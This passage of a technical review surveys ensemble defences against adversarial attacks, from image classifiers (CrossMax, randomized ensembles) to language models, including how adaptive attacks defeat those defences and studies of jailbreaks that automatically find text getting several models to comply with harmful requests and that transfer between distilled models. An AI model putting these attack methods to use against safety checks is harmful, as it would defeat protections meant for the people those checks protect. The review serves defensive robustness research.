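One of them, feature squeezing, classifies the original picture along with a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours, then flags the input if the probabilities differ too much. The Georgia Tech system compares its members' probabilities in much the same way. On MNIST, the combination required changes 23% larger than colour reduction did alone. On CIFAR-10, the attack found smaller changes against the combination (average L2 length 0.60) than against colour reduction alone (0.95). The combination can hardly be easier to fool than one of its parts, so the search against colour reduction probably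 missed smaller changes that would have worked. The size of the change an attack finds is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest change that would work.

The "specialists+1" defence is closer to a vote between models. It has one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the ten digits. The subsets come in complementary pairs, so exactly ten specialists can recognise each digit. For every picture, He and colleagues chose a wrong digit at random and made the general classifier and all ten specialists that can recognise that digit agree on it. This required changes 81% larger than for a single network. Under the square-root rule, eleven linear models with equal margins and weights at right angles would require changes 232% larger (own calculation).

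Even the 81% probably overstates what the specialists added. The baseline matches the average distortion of 1.38 that He and colleagues measured for untargeted attacks on a single network, but the attacks on the ensemble were targeted, and targeted attacks usually require larger changes.

The last defence combined three detectors that researchers had developed separately, and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. Evading all three while fooling the classifier raised the average L2 change on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18. He and colleagues suggested that the increase was small because examples made to evade one detector often evaded another. But examples made to evade a detector based on density estimates evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, while examples made to evade those two evaded the density detector 96% and 92% of the time. A defender who had tested transfer only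 from the density detector would have thought the three were a good combination.

One possible reply, from *ATHENA*, is that two or three transformations are too few, and that the members of a large, varied collection would cover more of one another's weaknesses. The square-root rule partly supports this, though the benefit grows slowly with the collection's size. However, *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested ensembles based on image transformations with adaptive attacks and found them less robust than expected. Another re-evaluation that year found something similar for ADP. *CARE* (2024) reviews the evidence for security applications and finds it still unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust.

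### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make the vote itself harder to manipulate. Their defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, builds an ensemble from the layers of a single network. They observed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the network's intermediate layers often still respond as if to a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each of several layers and let these classifiers vote. The network also receives noisy copies of the picture at four resolutions.

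Their voting rule, CrossMax, is meant to stop a single fooled member from dominating. It works on the scores that each member gives to the classes:

1. Subtract each member's highest score from all its scores, so that its preferred class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. Give each class the median of its remaining scores, or a fixed rank such as the third highest, and choose the class with the highest result.

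Suppose two members each score "cat" at 2 and "dog" at 1, while a third, fooled member scores "cat" at 0 and "dog" at 10. Averaging gives "dog" 4 and "cat" 1.33, so "dog" wins. Under CrossMax, the first step changes the "cat" and "dog" scores to 0 and −1 for the first two members, and to −10 and 0 for the fooled one. The second step changes nothing. The median is 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so "cat" wins (own calculation).

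Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, their model reached robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They also found that attacks on the model produced interpretable changes, such as features of the target class, and took this as a sign of real robustness.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the defence mainly made its weaknesses harder to find. In gradient masking, a model's local gradient does not point towards nearby adversarial examples, so an attack that follows the gradient fails even though such examples exist. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues altered the model so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the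 pictures.

The random noise caused part of the masking, and CrossMax caused much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, crafted adversarial examples against this simpler version, and used them to attack the real defence. They also averaged gradients over the random noise. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images for a model trained with the released code.

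| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Crafted against the version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from two different attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

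A single change could therefore defeat most of the layers on most pictures. With 100 pictures, the standard error of the final figures is about three percentage points (own calculation), far too small to explain the drop. The result is also a reason to treat the AutoAttack figures for jointly trained ensembles as upper limits, because an attack designed for a particular ensemble may succeed more often.

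The first version of this re-evaluation put the defence's accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that its attack had changed the images far more than allowed. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. A pixel could therefore change by as much as 160/255, 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

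Fort tested a stronger model that used all 54 layers and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than the corrected figure of 13.6% for the smaller model, but still less than half of the original claim.

He also argued that some successful attacks should not count against the defence because they change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience chose the same labels as the model, calling an altered picture of a house a road and an altered picture of the sea a mountain. But he showed only two pictures, and the audience chose from a short list of labels. Zhang and colleagues found some changes that people could interpret and others that they apparently could not. His objection may apply to particular pictures, but the evidence is too weak to justify restoring the defence's original figures.

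### Choosing a model at random for each query

A defence can also pick a different model or ensemble at random for each query, as the Georgia Tech procedure does. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) described an early defence that randomly altered each picture before classifying it. Repeated-step attacks crafted for one random pattern had almost no effect when the system used other patterns. Later adaptive attacks defeated this defence too.

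Random choice also has theoretical support. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot and colleagues (2020) proved that for any fixed classifier there is a more robust randomised one, at least against an attacker with a deterministic strategy. To build one, they proposed taking an adversarially trained network and training a second network on adversarial examples made for the first. The system then uses one of the two at random for each query.

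*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the usual test of randomized ensembles was unreliable. The test follows the gradient of the expected loss, which is the average of the members' losses weighted by how often the system uses each one. The resulting attack can be a compromise that fools neither member. For example, suppose two linear members are used equally often, with weights at right angles, margins of 1 and an L2 attack budget of 1.2. A step halfway between the two directions lowers each margin by only 0.85, so both members remain right and the test would report 100% accuracy. A full step against either member would fool it, which makes the true accuracy 50% (own calculation).

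Their own attack works through the members one at a time and keeps a change only if the change does not raise the system's expected accuracy. The table gives results for ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | Projected gradient descent | 45.7% |
| Random choice between two networks | Expected-loss attack | 61.1% |
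| Random choice between two networks | Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack | 40.7% |

The apparent gain of 15 percentage points became a loss of five. The random pair also did worse than the single network when tested with four other architectures and under an L2 budget. The system used the first network about 90% of the time. If the second had always been wrong, expected accuracy would have been 0.9 × 45.7% = 41.1% (own calculation), so the second network seems to have contributed almost nothing.

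Dbouk and Shanbhag then tested three networks trained with DVERGE to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on adversarial examples made for the others, so attacks rarely transferred. When one of the three was chosen at random, accuracy was 43.4% under the expected-loss attack but 14.9% under the new one. The new attack therefore fooled an average of about 2.6 of the three networks per picture, and a majority vote could have been right on at most 22% of the pictures (own calculations). This is direct evidence that low transfer between members is not enough to meet the condition for a majority vote. Adding adversarial training made DVERGE considerably more robust in other tests, but these networks were trained without it.

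In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two models helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each model wrong. Let R be the share on which the attacker can fool either model but no single change fools both. Random choice beats the better model alone if and only if:

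R > |η₁ − η₂|

The best policy is then to use each model half the time, which gives an error rate of ½(η₁ + η₂ − R). If the attacker can fool each model on 50% of inputs and R is 20%, random choice lowers the error to 40%. If no single change fooled both models, R would be 50% and the error 25%. This is the best possible result, since a random choice between two models cannot bring the error below half the larger error rate unless one model alone is already below that.

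The condition explains why the earlier training method failed. An attacker could fool its second network on every input, so η₂ was 1, and η₁ was about 0.54 for the ResNet-20 pair. Choosing between the networks at random would have helped only if, on more than 84% of the pictures where the first network was vulnerable, no single change fooled both (own calculation). The theorem by Pinot and colleagues guarantees that a better randomised classifier exists, but not that a given training method will find it.

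Random choice and voting also fail in different ways. Suppose an attacker can fool any one of three models but never two at once. A majority vote is then always right, while random choice is wrong a third of the time. If the attacker can fool any two models but never all three, the vote always fails, while random choice is still right a third of the time. Random choice is weaker when the attacker can resubmit a picture, because a model is picked at random again for each attempt. A change that fools half of the models will succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time (own calculations).

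Dbouk and Shanbhag used their results to design a training method called BARRE. They report that with BARRE, choosing one model at random for each query is about as robust as adversarial training or a full ensemble, and takes much less computation than the full ensemble. The main argument for randomisation is therefore that it saves computation. For ordinary ensembles, their comparison on CIFAR-10 suggests that a single larger adversarially trained network can match a leading ensemble method in both robustness and computing time.

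### When attackers do aim at one model

Some attackers have no reason to aim at the ensemble. One might craft examples against a popular public model and try them on many systems without knowing what protects each one. Another might know the target model from an earlier deployment and not realise that the defender has since added others. The Georgia Tech experiments represent these cases fairly well.

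An attacker who can submit pictures and see the ensemble's answers doesn't need to know anything about its members, because the attacker can treat the whole ensemble as one classifier. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes two ways to use such queries. The attacker can train a substitute model on the answers, or search for adversarial examples directly without computing gradients.

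An attacker who cannot query the target can still craft adversarial examples against a set of substitute models. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried this on Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose models and training data they did not know, without using queries to train a substitute. The service gave labels unrelated to the true one for 76% of the targeted examples they made against four networks, compared with 57% of those made against VGG-16 alone. These rates are only a rough guide, because they judged the labels by eye and the changes to the images were large.

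Keeping the members secret probably helps most when the defender trained them privately on data the attacker cannot obtain. The kappa procedure allows ready-made public models, which an attacker can download too. Liu, Chen and colleagues used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, among other networks, to craft their attacks three years before the Georgia Tech group chose both for its ImageNet pool.

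## Agreement and shared weaknesses among language models

Several language models can vote on the answer to a question, as image classifiers vote on a picture. They can also vote on whether to refuse a request, which matters when an attacker has written it to get around their safety training. Studies of ordinary questions have found that language models share many of their mistakes, and that more accurate models share more of them. Other studies have found that language models share weaknesses under attack, especially if one was trained on the output of another. It is still unclear whether agreement on ordinary questions predicts these shared weaknesses.

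### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adapted kappa to language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), modifies correctness kappa to count two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top answer.

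Label kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each model uses each label. This makes little sense for multiple-choice questions, where "A" has no fixed meaning because the options can appear in any order. CAPA estimates chance agreement from the models' accuracy instead.

The observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For N questions, it is:

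c_obs = (1/N) Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o), summed over all options o of all questions

Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If every question has K options, the agreement expected by chance is:

c_exp = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (K − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option, assuming that they spread their wrong answers evenly. CAPA then has the same form as kappa:

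CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose models A and B answer two questions with four options each. On the first question, A gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 and one wrong option 0.1, while B gives the same two options 0.8 and 0.2. On the second, A gives the correct option 0.1 and a wrong option 0.9, while B gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The probability that their answers match is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 on both questions. Each model gives the correct option 0.5 on average, so chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 0.33, and CAPA is 0.61.

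If B had put its 0.8 probability on a different wrong option in the second question, CAPA would be 0.07. Correctness kappa would be 1 in both cases, because both models prefer the correct option on the first question and a wrong one on the second (own calculations).

CAPA also depends on the models' confidence. Comparing A with itself gives 0.73 instead of 1 (own calculation), because two random draws from the same probabilities can differ. Two models can therefore score higher by becoming more confident, even if their preferred answers stay the same.

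For more than two models, Goel and colleagues average the observed agreement and the chance agreement over all pairs before applying the formula. Like average pairwise kappa, the result doesn't show whether different pairs share errors on the same questions.

### Similar models as judges and teachers

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the graders the correct answers. The graders gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves. The correlation between score and similarity, measured by CAPA, averaged 0.84. After controlling for the graded models' accuracy, which explains part of this, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader.

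In one case, a large Qwen model judged answers from a smaller Qwen model and a large Llama model. It marked 71% of the smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of the Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already learned the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, which was higher than the 79.2% averaged by the smaller models that taught them. Larger models tended to improve more when they were less similar to the smaller ones. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This suggests that models that make different mistakes can correct each other, as the argument for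 a diverse ensemble assumes.

However, such models may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Average similarity was higher among the more accurate models. Greater confidence could explain some of this, since it can raise CAPA by itself, but Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures of similarity. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they note that correlations can't show whether making models less similar would improve the results.

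### When two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which was how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions). When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM, on average. If the models had picked wrong options at random, the rates would have been about 13% and 33%.

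Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where a shared company added only 2.2 points. When both models were wrong, two that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same answer about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy did (own calculation).

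Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs. They measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a person's, and again found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

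Two models can often give the same answer when both are wrong, yet share few errors overall. If each has 90% accuracy and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of questions. Even if they agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer on 0.6% of all questions. Kim and colleagues' measure therefore shows whether two models are likely to choose the same answer when both are wrong, while correctness kappa shows whether they tend to be wrong at the same time.

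*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer. Each model answers every question five times, and each answer from one model is paired with each answer from the other. The score is the share of answer pairs that have the same wrong answer, out of those with at least one wrong answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions, the scores for four example pairs of models ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, so some pairs would be far more useful in a vote than others.

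Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, but the chance levels assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may be more likely to choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two good models would both give the true answer and both be marked wrong. CAPA has the same problem. Matching wrong answers can still win a vote, whatever their cause.

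### How many attacks it takes to fool a pool of models

These measures all use ordinary questions. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure shared weaknesses under attack instead. For a given input, such as a picture or a request, they ask how many different altered versions an attacker would need to fool a given share of a pool of models. A model counts as fooled if at least one of those versions fools it. For a pool of M models, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is:

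SAR = (smallest number of altered inputs that together fool the required share) / M

A low SAR means that the models have weaknesses in common, so a few altered inputs are enough to fool the required share of them. If no set of permitted inputs can do this, SAR is 1.

Suppose an attacker has three inputs to use against six models. Input X fools models 1, 2 and 3, input Y fools models 4, 5 and 6, and input Z fools models 2, 3, 4 and 5. The attacker needs only Z to fool at least four of the six models, so SAR for that share is 1/6, or 0.17. To fool all six, the attacker needs both X and Y, so SAR is 2/6, or 0.33.

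Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it with a greedy procedure. They craft an input against all the models at once, set aside the models it fools, and repeat the attack on the rest until they have fooled enough models. If a joint attack fools none of the remaining models, they attack one on its own. In the example, the procedure would probably start with Z because it fools the most models. Fooling models 1 and 6 would then take both X and Y, so the procedure would use three inputs and the estimated SAR would be 0.5 instead of 0.33.

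They prove a limit on this kind of error. Let k be the smallest possible number of inputs, k̂ the number that the procedure uses, and τ the number of models it must fool. If every attack fools at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible input would fool at that point, then:

k ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) · k

This guarantee is weak for small pools. For six models, even with perfect attacks (α = 1), the procedure could use up to 2.8 times the smallest number of inputs needed. If two inputs are enough, it could use as many as five, while attacking the models one at a time would take at most six (own calculation). α is also unknown, because measuring it would require knowing the best possible attack. The published values are therefore upper limits on SAR, and a better attack might show that the models share more weaknesses.

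Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the measure on MNIST, with three pools of 20 networks. The networks in the low-diversity pool differed only in their starting weights. Those in the medium-diversity pool also differed in their training data and settings, and the high-diversity pool also mixed fully connected and convolutional networks. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the high-diversity pool had a substantially higher SAR than the other two, and it still had the highest SAR at larger budgets. This is some evidence for mixing architectures. But the researchers chose how diverse to make each pool and did not measure the networks' agreement on natural inputs, so the test doesn't show whether kappa would have identified the most robust pool.

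SAR also does not directly measure whether a vote will succeed, because it adds up the models fooled by several different inputs, whereas an ensemble votes on one input at a time. In the example, fooling all six models takes two inputs, but Z alone fools a majority. A defender assessing a vote should therefore use the SAR for just over half of the models. If that value is 1/M, a single altered input can fool a majority.

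### Models trained by the same teacher

Developers often use distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This could give students of the same teacher the same weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training the 20 networks of the high-diversity pool on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher network. Fooling 85% of the networks then took substantially fewer altered inputs. Attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before, so testing each network separately would have missed the change.

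They then tested two pools of language models, one with five Qwen models and a Llama model, and the other with eight models from five developers. They trained both pools on output from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then on output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks searched automatically for text that would get several models to comply with a harmful request. The table shows the average number of attacks needed per request, over 100 requests. The majority figures were calculated for this report from the published SAR values.

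| Pool and number of models to fool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 output | After further training on Claude output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all six | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, at least four | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Eight models, all eight | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, at least five | 2.72 | 1.90 | 1.80 |

After both rounds of training, a single attack was usually enough to fool a majority of the six models. The DeepSeek-R1 training had the larger effect on the pool of eight, and the Claude training had the larger effect on the pool of six. However, the Claude training always came second, so its effect alone was not measured.

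The paper's abstract and main results name Claude Opus 4.6, while its introduction and parts of its appendix name Opus 4.5. These are probably two separate experiments, since the passages that mention Opus 4.5 describe models that other developers published and said they had trained on Opus 4.5's output.

It is less clear for the language models than for MNIST that shared weaknesses increased, because further training can also weaken each model's own tendency to refuse. In a pool of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1 output lowered SAR at 85% coverage by 15.0% and individual robustness by 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues interpret the larger drop in SAR as a sign that measuring SAR reveals risks to the whole pool sooner.

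But SAR can fall faster than individual robustness even if the models share no more weaknesses than before. Suppose each attack fools each model independently and leaves 70% of the remaining models unharmed. Fooling 85% of a large pool then takes about ln 0.15 / ln 0.70 = 5.3 attacks. If individual robustness falls by 5.3%, to 66.3%, it takes about 4.6 attacks, or 13% fewer (own calculation). A better test would compare students of one teacher with similar models trained by different teachers, but the paper describes no such comparison.

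In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained student models on the answers that other models, the teachers, gave to harmless requests. After this training, attacks that worked on the students transferred more often to their teachers. The teachers had not changed, so weaker refusals on their part cannot explain the result. The result comes from only three pairs of models, but in each pair the student and the teacher came from different model families.

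### Whether agreement predicts shared weaknesses

The three main measures answer different questions:

| Measure | Inputs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CAPA | Ordinary questions | How much more often two models give the same answer than their accuracy would predict |
| Kim and colleagues' agreement rate | Ordinary questions | How often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong |
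| SAR | Inputs altered by an attacker | How many different attacks it takes to fool a given share of a pool |

As of October 2026, no study seems to have measured both agreement on ordinary questions and shared vulnerability to attack in the same set of language models. Comparing the two would be the most direct test of whether low kappa, or low CAPA, can identify models with different weaknesses.

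The closest studies compare models' internal representations instead of their answers. Angell and colleagues measured how similar these representations were across 20 models, using harmless prompts. Whenever two models were very similar, an attack's success against one was a good predictor of its success against the other, but this was also true of some less similar pairs. A defender who chose models with different internal representations could therefore still choose models that share weaknesses. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.78 between similarity and attack transfer, but only for pairs within the same model family, and someone choosing an ensemble would usually be more interested in pairs from different families.

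Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied how such differences arise. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Chang and colleagues started with small models whose main training, called pretraining, used 25 different collections of text, with three separate runs for each collection. They then trained two versions of each model on the same safety examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. They tested each one 20 times on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

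| What the two models share | Correlation between the prompts that work on them | How well the first model's most effective prompts work on the second |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99% as often |
| The same text, but different runs | 0.811 | 93% as often |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 | 92% as often |

The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on the first model. Retraining a model from scratch changed which prompts worked on it, and also using different training text made little further difference. But the most effective prompts still worked almost as often on the other models, so an ensemble of separately trained models might offer little protection against them.

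These models had at most a billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the leading systems, and all belonged to one family. The automated grader also missed many refusals, although human labels confirmed the effect of the pretraining run in four of the models. Chang and colleagues did not test whether the models also made different mistakes on ordinary questions, but they have released the models and the results for each prompt, so other researchers could test this.
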